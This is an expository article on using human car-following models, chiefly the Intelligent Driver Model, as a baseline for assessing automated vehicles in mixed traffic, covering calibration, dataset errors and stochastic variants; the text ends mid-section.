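# Human car-following models as a baseline for judging automated vehicles in mixed traffic

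## Car following and the case for a human baseline

Car following is the part of driving in which a vehicle adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Traffic researchers have written formulas for it since at least the early 1960s, and they fit those formulas to recorded human driving. Now that automated vehicles share the road with people, the fitted formulas also serve as a baseline for judging those vehicles. The argument is that if an automated vehicle follows the car ahead as people do, or better, it is fit to drive among them. This argument depends on six premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

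### Leader, follower and acceleration law

In a simple example, one car follows another on a motorway, both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car in front is the leader and the one behind is the follower. The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, here 40 metres. The time gap is the gap divided by the follower's speed, here 1.6 seconds. Many papers loosely call this the time headway, but strictly, headway also includes the leader's length. With a five-metre leader, it would be 1.8 seconds.

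Now the leader slows to 20 metres per second. The speed difference, leader minus follower, is minus five metres per second, so the gap begins to shrink by five metres every second. The driver behind notices, eases off the accelerator, perhaps brakes a little, and settles at the lower speed with a somewhat shorter gap.

An acceleration law puts this episode into a formula. Its inputs are the follower's speed, the gap and the speed difference, and its output is the follower's acceleration, which is negative under braking. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, treat every driving policy as a mapping of this general kind, from what the driver observes to what the driver does, whether the mapping is an equation or a neural network. One of the simplest equations appears in Shang and Wang's *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise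 control and adaptive cruise control* (2026). It describes adaptive cruise control (ACC), the driver-assistance system that keeps a set speed or time gap while a human remains responsible:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − τ × speed − η) + k₂ × speed difference

Here τ is the target time gap, η is the gap at a standstill, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system responds to a wrong gap and to a speed difference. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 1.4 seconds, η is 5 metres, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.4. At 25 metres per second the desired gap is then exactly 40 metres, so the first term is zero, and the leader's slowing produces braking of 2 metres per second squared. A second later the follower's speed is about 23 metres per second, the gap is about 36 metres, and the braking has eased to roughly 1.3 metres per second squared. Repeating the calculation in small time steps produces a whole trajectory.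 To calibrate the model, a researcher chooses the parameters so that this trajectory agrees with a recorded one.

Car-following laws for human drivers use the same inputs. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, is the one that recurs throughout this literature.

How each vehicle follows the one ahead affects the whole road, because a lane in steady flow carries one vehicle per headway. A headway of 1.8 seconds gives 2,000 vehicles an hour, while 2.3 seconds gives about 1,565. The strength and timing of each follower's reaction also determine whether a small slowdown grows or fades as it passes down the line. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) says physics-based car-following laws remain widely used because researchers can link their parameters directly to capacity, the spread of disturbances and traffic waves.

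### Cruise control, automated vehicles and learned controllers

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using evidence about one kind of machine driver in arguments about another. The usual way to sort them is the scale in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. The level describes whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. ACC by itself is Level 1. Under the standard, the person at the wheel remains the driver throughout, even, in SAE's example, after they stop watching the road. ACC and lane centring together make Level 2. The term automated vehicle (AV), in its strict sense, applies only from Level 3 upwards, where the system performs the complete driving task, at least under set conditions. PAVE's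 *SAE Levels* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, uses a local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4.

A "learned controller" is a driving policy produced by training, on recorded driving or in simulation, rather than written by hand as rules. The term describes how the policy was made, so it is not tied to an SAE level. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy for the whole driving task that learned by trial, error and reward over 500 million simulated samples, though an AV can run on hand-written rules instead. Machine learning is also used in cruise control. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews, among other systems, one that learns an individual driver's following style.

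Commercial secrecy makes the mixing worse, because manufacturers do not publish their algorithms and academics have to substitute models they can specify. Di and Shi found that most studies equate AVs with driver-assistance systems, connected cruise control or commercial functions such as Tesla's Autopilot. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) reports that studies most often represent AVs with the IDM and ACC formulas. Yet *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (2025) notes that the IDM is also a standard model of human drivers in simulations of mixed traffic. Shang and Wang report that, after calibration, it also reproduces commercial ACC cars accurately. A simulation that compares "automated" with "human" vehicles may therefore be comparing two sets of parameters in the same equation.

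Shang and Wang cite field experiments in which commercial ACC cars amplified small speed changes down a line of vehicles and kept larger time gaps than typical human drivers. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) also cites larger gaps for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, and describes them as a possible safety benefit. This similarity in gaps does not show that driverless taxis also amplify speed changes. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, state that their automated benchmark is commercial ACC and not full autonomy, and that they had to simulate the line of ACC cars because no large naturalistic dataset of such lines exists. The term "automated vehicle" does not reliably distinguish the two, since Shang and Wang call ACC cars the first generation of automated vehicles.

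### Three uses of a human model

Researchers and regulators use models of human drivers as a standard that an automated vehicle must meet, as the simulated traffic around the vehicle under test, and as behaviour for the vehicle to imitate. The requirements for the model differ between these uses, which is easy to forget because the same formula can appear in all three.

Regulators now use the human driver as a benchmark. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require them to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules start at Level 3 and do not cover ACC, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and they do not prescribe a formula. The proposed guidance, summarised on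 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page, treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general comparator, presumes no single approach better than another, and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Some use a reference driver, a simulated human whose performance in a conflict the AV must equal. An average motorist is not a good enough model for this purpose. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a reference driver must recognise risk in time and have the skill of an experienced driver in an emergency.

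Simulated traffic needs nearly the opposite. Wang and colleagues want these models to resemble human drivers, both aggressive and defensive, who react to the vehicles around them and make errors. If every simulated driver were flawless, the vehicle under test would not meet the situations it should be tested on. On calibration, they warn that a model can produce human-looking trajectories and still interact badly with the vehicles around it.

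A related difficulty arises when the AV itself uses a model of other drivers to predict how they will respond. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, trained such a model on each of 3,279 lane changes from recorded highway traffic. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, even in the same conditions it had been trained on. A simple measure of fit can miss these failures, because a path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a short sideways distance from the path the human took.

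Finally, imitating human drivers makes sense only if their behaviour is worth copying. Di and Shi observe that transport researchers tend to see human driving as unstable and random, and believe a well-designed controller can improve on it, whereas roboticists, who do not usually look at traffic as a whole, see human drivers as intelligent agents for AVs to emulate.

The IDM shows how a model can suit one use and fail another. nuPlan is a simulator, based on real driving data, for testing planners, the part of an AV that chooses its path and speed. When its surrounding cars react to the vehicle under test, they follow the IDM, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the developers' description of the benchmark. One of the strongest planners on nuPlan, PDM-Closed, also extends this model of human car following. It generates several candidate paths, simulates them and picks the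 best. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles that had learned their behaviour from recorded driving. On a set of difficult scenes, this change reversed the order of PDM-Closed and PlanTF, a planner trained to imitate human drivers. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33 points, while PlanTF rose from 60.34 to 73.41.

Peng and colleagues also replayed the recorded human drive as if it were a planner. It scored 68.80 among IDM cars, below PDM-Closed, and 85.85 among the learned cars, above every planner in the comparison. Part of the difference arises because a replay cannot react when the surrounding cars depart from the recording, and IDM cars depart from it more. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed scored higher than PlanTF in both kinds of traffic. The scenes also include junctions, where a formula for following the car ahead is of little use,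 so the result does not establish how well the IDM describes motorway following. It does show that a model's success in driving one car is weak evidence that it can simulate the surrounding traffic.

### The six premises

The full argument for the baseline is that a controller is safe to release into mixed traffic, where human-driven and automated vehicles share the road, if it matches or beats the human acceleration law. This argument depends on the following premises.

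1. Researchers can measure the human response as a law. "Drives like a person" is otherwise an impression, and two assessors may disagree about it without either being wrong. The choice of law has consequences too. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) put a newly derived law and the IDM through one simulated test, in which a car at 24 metres per second cuts in 40 metres ahead of a follower doing 30 and later brakes to a stop. Neither follower crashed, but the responses differed in size and timing, so a controller close to one law would have been some way off the other.

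2. A description of the spread in human responses is good enough to tell normal driving from abnormal. Drivers differ from one another, and the same driver seldom responds twice in the same way. Measured against a single curve, almost every human would fail. The yardstick therefore has to be a band, such as the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap at each speed, which Zhou and colleagues use, and somebody has to justify where its edges lie.

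3. Human traffic is a good enough collective standard. A controller could copy a typical driver perfectly and thereby copy that driver's contribution to phantom jams, the stop-and-go waves that arise without a visible cause. Matching people is a recommendation only if the traffic that people produce together is acceptable, or if the law makes clear by how much a machine has to do better.

4. Passing in simulation predicts behaviour on the road. Road testing alone cannot carry the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation from German fatal-accident figures that an AV would have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human-driven vehicles. Much of the evidence will therefore come from simulated traffic, and it is worth only as much as the resemblance between that traffic and the real kind.

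5. Good ordinary following indicates safety when something goes wrong. Recordings of car following consist overwhelmingly of uneventful driving, and as Wang and colleagues point out, routine situations bring out a driver's typical behaviour, while the limits of the driver's ability usually appear only in critical ones. Someone who merely wants to know whether a controller will start jams can do without this premise. Someone who wants to call it safe cannot.

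6. The yardstick means the same for a machine as for a person, and it stays fixed. At 25 metres per second a driver who needs a full second to react uses up 25 metres before braking begins; a controller that needs a fifth of a second uses five. An identical gap then gives the two quite different margins, and a comparison of gaps has to allow for that. The baseline must also hold still while AVs spread. Wang and colleagues assume that AVs are few and that the surrounding vehicles have human drivers, and a law fitted under those conditions stays valid later only if people go on driving around machines as they drove around each other.

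## How an acceleration law is obtained from recorded driving

The first of the six premises, that researchers can measure the human response as a law, depends on the formula they choose, the recording they fit it to and how they fit it. The usual formula is the IDM.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, built the IDM to reproduce the jams that detectors had recorded on several German freeways. In the form that most later studies use, it consists of two equations:

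acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T − v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the follower's speed, s is the gap and Δv is the speed difference. The quantity s* is the gap the driver wants at that moment. When the follower is closing in, Δv is negative, so the last term makes s* longer. The other five symbols are the parameters:

- v₀, the desired speed, which the driver would settle at on an empty road
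- T, the desired time gap
- s₀, the gap at a standstill
- a, the maximum acceleration
- b, the comfortable deceleration, which the driver uses in an ordinary approach to a slower vehicle

On an empty road, the gap s is very large and the last term in the bracket is negligible. The car then starts from rest with acceleration a and accelerates less as its speed approaches v₀. Behind a leader, the last term dominates, and the follower brakes when s is too short compared with s*.

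If both vehicles hold the same steady speed, the acceleration and the speed difference are zero, and the equations give the gap directly:

equilibrium gap = (s₀ + v × T) / √(1 − (v / v₀)⁴)

For example, a follower drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a desired speed of 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h), a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres. The numerator is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 metres. The speed ratio is 0.6, so the denominator is √(1 − 0.6⁴), or about 0.933. The gap is therefore 32 / 0.933, or about 34.3 metres.

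That is a time gap of 1.72 seconds, although T is 1.5. At 30 metres per second the same driver would keep a gap of about 80 metres, or 2.7 seconds, because a driver who is nearly at the desired speed has little reason to follow closely. Treating T from a fitted IDM as the driver's time gap therefore understates the gap, by a large margin in fast traffic.

If the leader now slows to 18 metres per second, with a at 1 and b at 2.25 metres per second squared, the desired gap s* rises from 32 to 45 metres and the follower brakes at about 0.9 metres per second squared. The formula produces much stronger braking in an emergency. A car approaching a stationary obstacle 50 metres away at 20 metres per second needs to brake at a steady 4 metres per second squared to stop in time, but the braking term that depends on closing speed alone already gives about 7. Treiber and colleagues designed this overreaction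 to bring the situation back under control, and it makes the model collision-free. An IDM driver therefore avoids rear-end crashes because of how the equation is built, regardless of what the recorded drivers would have done.

### What the earlier models assumed about the driver

The oldest family of car-following models came from research at General Motors in the 1950s. In the version that Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021) analyse in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, acceleration equals a constant times the speed difference, divided by a power of the gap. The driver responds to one stimulus, the leader's relative speed. Treiber and colleagues point out that such a driver will not brake when two metres behind a leader at motorway speed if their speeds match, and has no desired speed once the leader is gone.

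In Gipps's model, the driver is more prudent and never goes too fast to stop safely if the leader brakes. The model gives realistic braking and no accidents. Without added random fluctuations, however, it produces no traffic instabilities, which is a drawback for studying phantom jams.

The optimal velocity model of Bando and colleagues assumes that drivers have an ideal speed for every gap and adjust their speed towards it, ignoring how fast the gap is closing. Treiber and colleagues calculate that, with typical parameters, these drivers avoid crashes only if they adjust their speed within 0.9 seconds. Realistic adjustment times are around 10 seconds in a city and 40 seconds on a freeway. These criticisms come from researchers who were proposing a replacement, but the model's equations clearly have no term for the closing speed.

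### Fitting the law to a recording

*Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (Kesting and Treiber, 2008) gives a worked example of calibration. Bosch collected the data in 1995 by sending a car with a forward radar along a Stuttgart street during the afternoon peak. The three recordings lasted 250, 400 and 300 seconds, each with a different driver.

Calibration begins with choosing leader-follower pairs, and this choice affects the result. In the third Stuttgart recording, the leader turned off after 144 seconds, so the gap jumped to the next car ahead and the simulated gap had to be changed to match. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, describe a Los Angeles driver who let the gap shrink while speeding up, probably to prepare a lane change. Including those seconds, which they left out of the fit, would have made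 the desired time gap T negative. Studies of camera data make such choices for many pairs at once. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*, took 1,041 pairs from fifteen minutes of traffic on one California freeway.

The researcher then simulates a follower behind the recorded leader, starting with the real follower's speed and gap. The leader moves exactly as recorded, while the formula alone determines the follower's acceleration. At each instant the researcher compares the simulated gap with the recorded one, then combines the differences into a single error. Kesting and Treiber tried three error measures. A relative error gives most weight to close following, since a 5-metre difference is a 100% error at a gap of 5 metres and a 5% error at 100 metres. An absolute error gives more weight to long gaps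 at high speed. Their mixed measure is a compromise between the two.

Finally, a search algorithm looks for the parameters that make the error smallest. Kesting and Treiber used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of parameter sets, recombines the better ones, alters them at random and repeats until the best score stops improving. These are their results for the IDM with the mixed measure:

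| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 69.9 | 69.9 | 16.1 |
| Desired time gap T (s) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| Standstill gap s₀ (m) | 2.33 | 2.82 | 1.52 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Remaining gap error | 20.7% | 26.2% | 13.0% |

Across both models they tested and all three measures, the errors lay between 11% and 29%, which they call typical of such studies.

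Fitting speed instead of gap would have given different parameters. The gap is the running total of past speed differences, so small but persistent speed errors accumulate. A simulated car that is half a metre per second too slow for a minute ends up 30 metres too far back, yet a fit to speed hardly penalises this. Such a fit is also barely sensitive to s₀ and T, because a car that copies the recorded speeds exactly from 20 metres too far behind has no speed error. Fitting the gap also constrains speed, since a simulated car cannot keep the right gap for long at the wrong speed. For this reason, both Kesting and Treiber's study and the later one recommend fitting the gap.

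A third option skips the simulation and compares the formula's acceleration with the recorded acceleration at each instant. Treiber and Kesting used both this and the gap-based method to fit the same formula to the same 300-second recording. The instant-by-instant fit gave a maximum acceleration of 0.51 and a comfortable deceleration of 1.47 metres per second squared. Fitting the absolute gap error nearly swapped these values, to 1.46 and 0.63, and raised T from 1.02 to 1.27 seconds. Treiber and Kesting trust the gap-based figures more because noise in the recorded accelerations seems to lower the estimate of maximum acceleration.

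Errors in a simulated trajectory also carry over from one moment to the next, because each step starts where the last one ended. Standard software treats these errors as independent, so it understates the margin of error for the parameters. Treiber and Kesting confirmed this by generating artificial recordings with known parameters and realistic noise. The estimates from these recordings varied more than the software indicated.

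It is hard to tell from published papers how much of a calibration result comes from the method and how much from the person applying it. In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) examined the calibration of whole motorway simulations, which covers lane-changing and traffic demand as well as car following. They argue that much supposedly automatic calibration rests on manual work that papers rarely document, such as choosing the range for each parameter or leaving some parameters out. All but one of the benchmarks and comparative studies they traced used their own implementation of the optimisation method, even when the method had the same name. They have released an open benchmark in which the published code is the whole method, but it is too new to have shown which methods work best.

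### Behaviour that the recording never shows

Kesting and Treiber's results for city driving in Stuttgart include an estimated desired speed of 69.9 metres per second, or about 250 km/h. This value reflects the upper limit of 70 m/s that they set for the search, not the driver's preference. In the first two recordings, the driver was always following another vehicle, so any desired speed well above the leader's reproduces the drive equally well, and the error hardly changes between 60 and 250 km/h. Only the third recording gives a believable estimate, 58 km/h, because it includes a short stretch of free driving.

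The comfortable deceleration has the same problem. It is revealed when a driver approaches something slower from a distance, and Treiber and Kesting found only one such approach in their 300-second recording. It came in the first 20 seconds, with gentle braking of about 0.5 metres per second squared. The fitted b of 0.63 reflects that episode, not how hard the same person would brake if a child ran out. In another city recording, the driver was simply following another vehicle 72% of the time and never cruised freely. An unconstrained fit to that recording gave a desired speed of roughly 1,000 km/h and a comfortable deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared.

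Their remedy is to fix the parameters that cannot be estimated from the data at harmless values and fit the rest. Doing so in that recording changed T only from 1.03 to 1.02 seconds and left the quality of fit unchanged. This is sound practice for simulating dense traffic, but two of the five numbers in the resulting "human law" would be assumptions, and a reader who sees only the finished parameter list cannot tell which two.

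A recording can contain plenty of variation and still leave a parameter undetermined. Wang, Delle Monache and Work show this for the cruise-control law from the first section, without its standstill gap η. In their example, τ is 2.236 seconds, k₂ is 0.4472, and the follower starts 72.7 metres behind the leader at 32.5 metres per second. The leader's speed varies, but the follower's trajectory is the same whether k₁, the strength of the response to a gap error, is 1 or 0.001. The starting gap is exactly τ times the speed, so the gap error starts at zero, and because k₂ equals 1/τ, the response to the speed difference keeps it there. The follower never has a gap error to correct, so k₁ cannot be determined from the recording.

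Their result for the IDM is more reassuring. In principle, a trajectory determines the model's parameters uniquely for almost any starting condition, and in their numerical test with nearly error-free data, only similar parameter sets gave the same trajectory. The result is much less favourable when they allow for measurement error. Good calibrations on real data leave a mean squared gap error of 1 to 2 square metres, and IDM drivers with clearly different parameters already cannot be told apart within an error of 1 square metre. Wang, Delle Monache and Work warn that this ambiguity can carry over into conclusions about string stability, the property that a disturbance shrinks as it passes down a line of vehicles.

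### The trajectory datasets and their errors

A radar car records one follower at a time. To study many drivers, researchers film a stretch of road from above and use software to track every vehicle. The dataset with the longest history, NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), comes from a US government project. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described it as the most detailed and accurate field data of its kind. The NGSIM figures below come from *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008), and the others come from *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

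| Dataset | Place and year | Cameras | Road length | Hours | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | Emeryville, California, 2005 | 7 on a tower block | about 500 m | 0.75 | 5,648 |
| NGSIM US-101 | Los Angeles, 2005 | 8 on a tower block | 640 m | 0.75 | 6,101 |
| highD | Cologne area, 2018 | 1 on a drone | 420 m | 16.5 | 110,500 |
| HIGH-SIM | I-75, Florida, 2021 | 3, airborne | 2.44 km | 2 | not stated |
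| I-24 MOTION | Nashville, Tennessee, 2022 | 276 on 40 roadside poles | 6.75 km | 47 | about 600,000 |

The best-known fault in the NGSIM data is its unrealistic accelerations. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of the accelerations exceeded 3 metres per second squared in either direction, as did two thirds of those in an earlier prototype set from the same site. If the data were accurate, some drivers would have been switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) calibrated models of human driving on NGSIM to design a controller, and found that over 11% of the accelerations in one fifteen-minute file were this large.

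The cameras measure position, so acceleration has to be calculated from the differences between successive positions, divided by the square of the time step. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in acceleration is √6 × σ / (time step)². At ten pictures a second, a position error of 10 centimetres gives an acceleration error of about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. Errors in neighbouring pictures are seldom independent, so the error in real data is smaller. Thiemann and colleagues smoothed the positions over half a second, the speeds over one second and the accelerations over four seconds. Smoothing this strong removes the jitter, but it also makes real, sudden braking look gentler than it was.

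Others doubted that smoothing was enough. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) described trajectory quality as a vastly underestimated problem and proposed tests for it, including one based on how abruptly the acceleration changes. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (2017), Coifman and Li concluded that cleaning or interpolating the reported data could not repair it, because the tracking itself had gone wrong. In *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (2022), they laid the reported track of one truck over the original video. Along 80 metres of road, the error in the reported position ranged from 1.2 metres in one direction to 7.3 metres in the other. Hundreds of studies had used the dataset by then, and such errors had largely gone unnoticed because a few metres are too small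 to see on a plot of a whole journey.

The faults are also concentrated in the data that are most useful for calibrating how drivers respond. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports problems at almost every shockwave, the moving front at which vehicles brake into slower traffic.

How much this damages a fitted law depends on the type of error. Treiber and Kesting found that smoothing their radar data over as much as a second left a gap-based fit essentially unchanged, and their preliminary results suggested the same for the NGSIM data. Jitter is therefore tolerable if the researcher fits the gap and ignores the recorded accelerations. Misplaced vehicles are a more serious problem, because a 7-metre error is a fifth of the 34.3-metre equilibrium gap worked out above, and no choice of error measure removes it.

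Corrected versions of NGSIM exist. In 2025, Zhou, Yan and colleagues still used one by Montanino and Punzo, which repairs implausible speeds and accelerations in part of the I-80 data. According to *The highD Dataset* (2018), correcting the reported trajectories is not always enough, and researchers sometimes have to extract the vehicles from the video again by hand. The 2022 shockwave study used a neural network to reprocess the video and released its own reconstruction.

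There is less and less reason to start new work from NGSIM, but its replacements also have limits. A drone filmed highD from almost directly overhead, which avoids many of the problems of a slanting view, but a car at 100 km/h crosses the 420 metres of road in view in 15 seconds. Few drivers will cruise freely, approach a slower vehicle and settle behind it in that time, so a fit will again often fail to identify some parameters, this time because the tracks are short. I-24 MOTION keeps a car in view for about four minutes, but Gloudemans and colleagues acknowledge that its tracks sometimes break into fragments and that its camera poles sway in strong wind.

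Some recent projects measure their errors and publish them with the data. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026), filmed by several drones at once, reports checks of 8,242 trajectories from a single flight for false interruptions and for agreement between position and speed. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), researchers filmed 2.2 kilometres of a Phoenix street, noted by hand when each vehicle passed fixed points, and used the discrepancies to estimate how wrong a gap or a speed difference was likely to be. A calibration can then account for this uncertainty, which the first decade of NGSIM studies had no good way to do.

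### What the fitted numbers mean

Even with better data, the parameters will not directly measure a driver's preferences. Kesting and Treiber tested how well parameters transfer by simulating each Stuttgart recording with those fitted to the others. On the third recording, the gap error was 13% with its own parameters, 27% with those of the second and 41% with those of the first. The IDM never crashed with borrowed parameters, but a rival model did with one set. Borrowed parameters fit worse partly because the drivers differed and partly because the situations did.

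Even the standstill gap, s₀, which seems directly measurable, is a compromise when fitted. The third driver stopped at red lights 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres behind the car in front, and the fitted value was 1.52 metres. Kesting and Treiber call such a model an "effective" description, meaning that it averages over behaviour that varies from moment to moment.

Kesting and Treiber also added a reaction time to the model, expecting a better fit, but the fit did not improve. Short delays made no difference, and delays close to the fitted time gap made the simulated car crash. Real drivers take about a second to react, so Kesting and Treiber infer that drivers compensate by anticipating what the leader will do. The recordings may also be unable to separate the effect of the delay from that of anticipation. Either way, a fitted IDM does not provide an estimate of the driver's reaction time, so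 anyone comparing that driver with an automated vehicle will need to get the figure elsewhere.

A close fit does not show that the formula describes the driver's mental processes. Treiber and Kesting note that most studies cannot get the error below about 20%, whichever model they use, and they prefer to judge models by whether the parameters are plausible and stable. The IDM's parameters were more stable than its rival's when the error measure changed, which is a fair reason to use it as a baseline.

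*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* warns that fitted IDM parameters depend on the data source, the error measure and the fitting procedure, so a difference between "human" and "automated" parameters from separate studies may partly be a difference between the studies. A fitted T of 1.30 seconds means that an IDM follower with this value, and the four others fitted alongside it, would have kept roughly the recorded gaps behind the same leader on the same street.

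## The spread of human responses

With fixed parameters, the IDM has one equilibrium gap for each speed, but real drivers vary their gap even at a steady speed. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 25 cars drove in single file along a 3.2-kilometre road in Hefei, China. The driver of the second car held about 25 km/h, almost exactly the speed of the car in front. Until 174 seconds into the recording, the two cars stayed about 15 metres apart, measured from the same point on each. The distance then began to vary and grew to more than 30 metres, while the speeds hardly changed. If the cars were five metres long, the time gap rose from about 1.4 seconds to over 3.6.

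Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may barely respond to the gap within some range, as long as they match the speed of the car ahead, or their preferred gap may change from time to time. In either case, researchers who used a single curve of gap against speed would count part of this ordinary drive as abnormal. The second premise depends on how accurately they can instead draw a band of gaps for each speed.

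### Three sources of variation

Some of the spread in a set of recordings comes from lasting differences between drivers, such as one preferring to follow at a gap of one second and another at two. Some arises because the same driver responds differently to the same situation on different occasions. The rest is measurement error. A baseline should allow for both kinds of human variation but not for measurement error, which makes the range wider than human behaviour warrants.

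Ordinary calibration does not separate the sources of error. Kesting and Treiber attributed the errors in their Stuttgart fits to differences between drivers, changes in each driver's behaviour along the way, and noise in the data. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016), which used NGSIM recordings, gives a rough idea of how much differences between drivers add to the error. Errors rose from 8.3–12.5% in fits to one follower at a time to 12.8–32.4% in fits to several drivers at once, because one set of parameters had to describe different drivers.

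Some of the variation within one driver is also systematic. Zhou, Yan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of drivers behaved differently when accelerating than when decelerating. A driver who does this consistently is following a more complicated rule, which a better formula could capture. The random part is the variation that remains when the same driver meets the same situation again, which hardly ever happens in ordinary traffic.

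In *On the calibration of stochastic car following models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had one person follow an automated car nine times on a 1.5-kilometre test road, with the car driving the same speed programme each time. The gaps differed significantly in 31 of the 36 pairs of runs, but the speeds did not differ significantly in any. The researchers concluded that drivers tend to reproduce their speed rather than their gap. The speed result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compared averages, and anyone who starts and stops behind the same leader covers nearly the same distance in the same time, and so has nearly the same average speed. The gap result is better evidence because the driver was free to choose the gap.

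### Two ways to make the IDM random

One way to represent this variation is to add noise to the acceleration. In the version that Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, analyse, the equation becomes:

acceleration = IDM acceleration + white noise of intensity Q

"White" means the noise at each instant is independent of the noise at every other instant. A typical Q is 0.2 m²/s³. If nothing corrected the noise, the variance of the speed after t seconds would be Q × t, so the speed would typically be off by 0.45 metres per second after one second and 1 metre per second after five. The IDM part does correct it, by making the car brake when it has drifted too close.

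The other way keeps the acceleration formula and varies the desired time gap T at random. Jiang and colleagues proposed this model, the two-dimensional IDM (2D-IDM), to explain their experiment. In each short time step Δt, T has a probability p × Δt of jumping to a new random value between a lower limit T₁ and an upper limit T₂. They set the limits at 0.5 and 1.9 seconds and p at 0.15 per second, so T changes every 6.7 seconds on average. The follower in the previous section, who kept an equilibrium gap of 34.3 metres at 20 metres per second, would now aim for a gap between 12.9 and 42.9 metres. The model is called two-dimensional because the driver's desired gaps cover an area instead of a line on a plot of gap against speed.

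A driver's misjudgement usually lasts a while, but successive values of white noise are unrelated. In 2006, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing had already modelled persistent errors in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, so that a simulated driver who overestimates the gap now will probably still overestimate it a moment later. Treiber and Kesting also tried drivers who keep the same acceleration until it differs from the formula's value by more than a threshold, which varies at random up to about 1 metre per second squared. These drivers hold one acceleration for 1 to 20 seconds.

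The choice affects simulated traffic as well as single drivers. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) describes how noise can set off stop-and-go waves, while Zhou, Jin and colleagues argue that the variability of real drivers damps them.

### Why common methods lose the spread

A random model produces a different trajectory each time it runs, even with the same parameters. The researcher must therefore compare one recording with perhaps 200 simulated runs and turn the comparison into a single number. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, show that three common ways of doing this give wrong estimates of the spread.

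A made-up case shows the problem. Suppose that a driver repeats one situation many times, and that at a certain moment the gap averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The model already has the right average, and only its spread is still open. If both distributions are normal, the expected penalties are as follows, with lower values better:

| Standard deviation in the model | Average squared error of the runs | Squared error of the mean run | Energy score |
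|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 9 | 9 | 2.39 |
| 3 m (correct) | 18 | 9 | 1.69 |
| 6 m | 45 | 9 | 1.97 |

Many calibrations compute the error of each simulated run and average the results. The expected squared error is then the squared difference between the human and simulated averages, plus the human variance, plus the simulated variance. The simulated variance counts as error even when it matches the human variance, so the search algorithm reduces it to zero and returns a model with no randomness. This had already happened with real recordings in the 2023 study, where the fitted 2D-IDM's predictions shrank from a band to practically a line.

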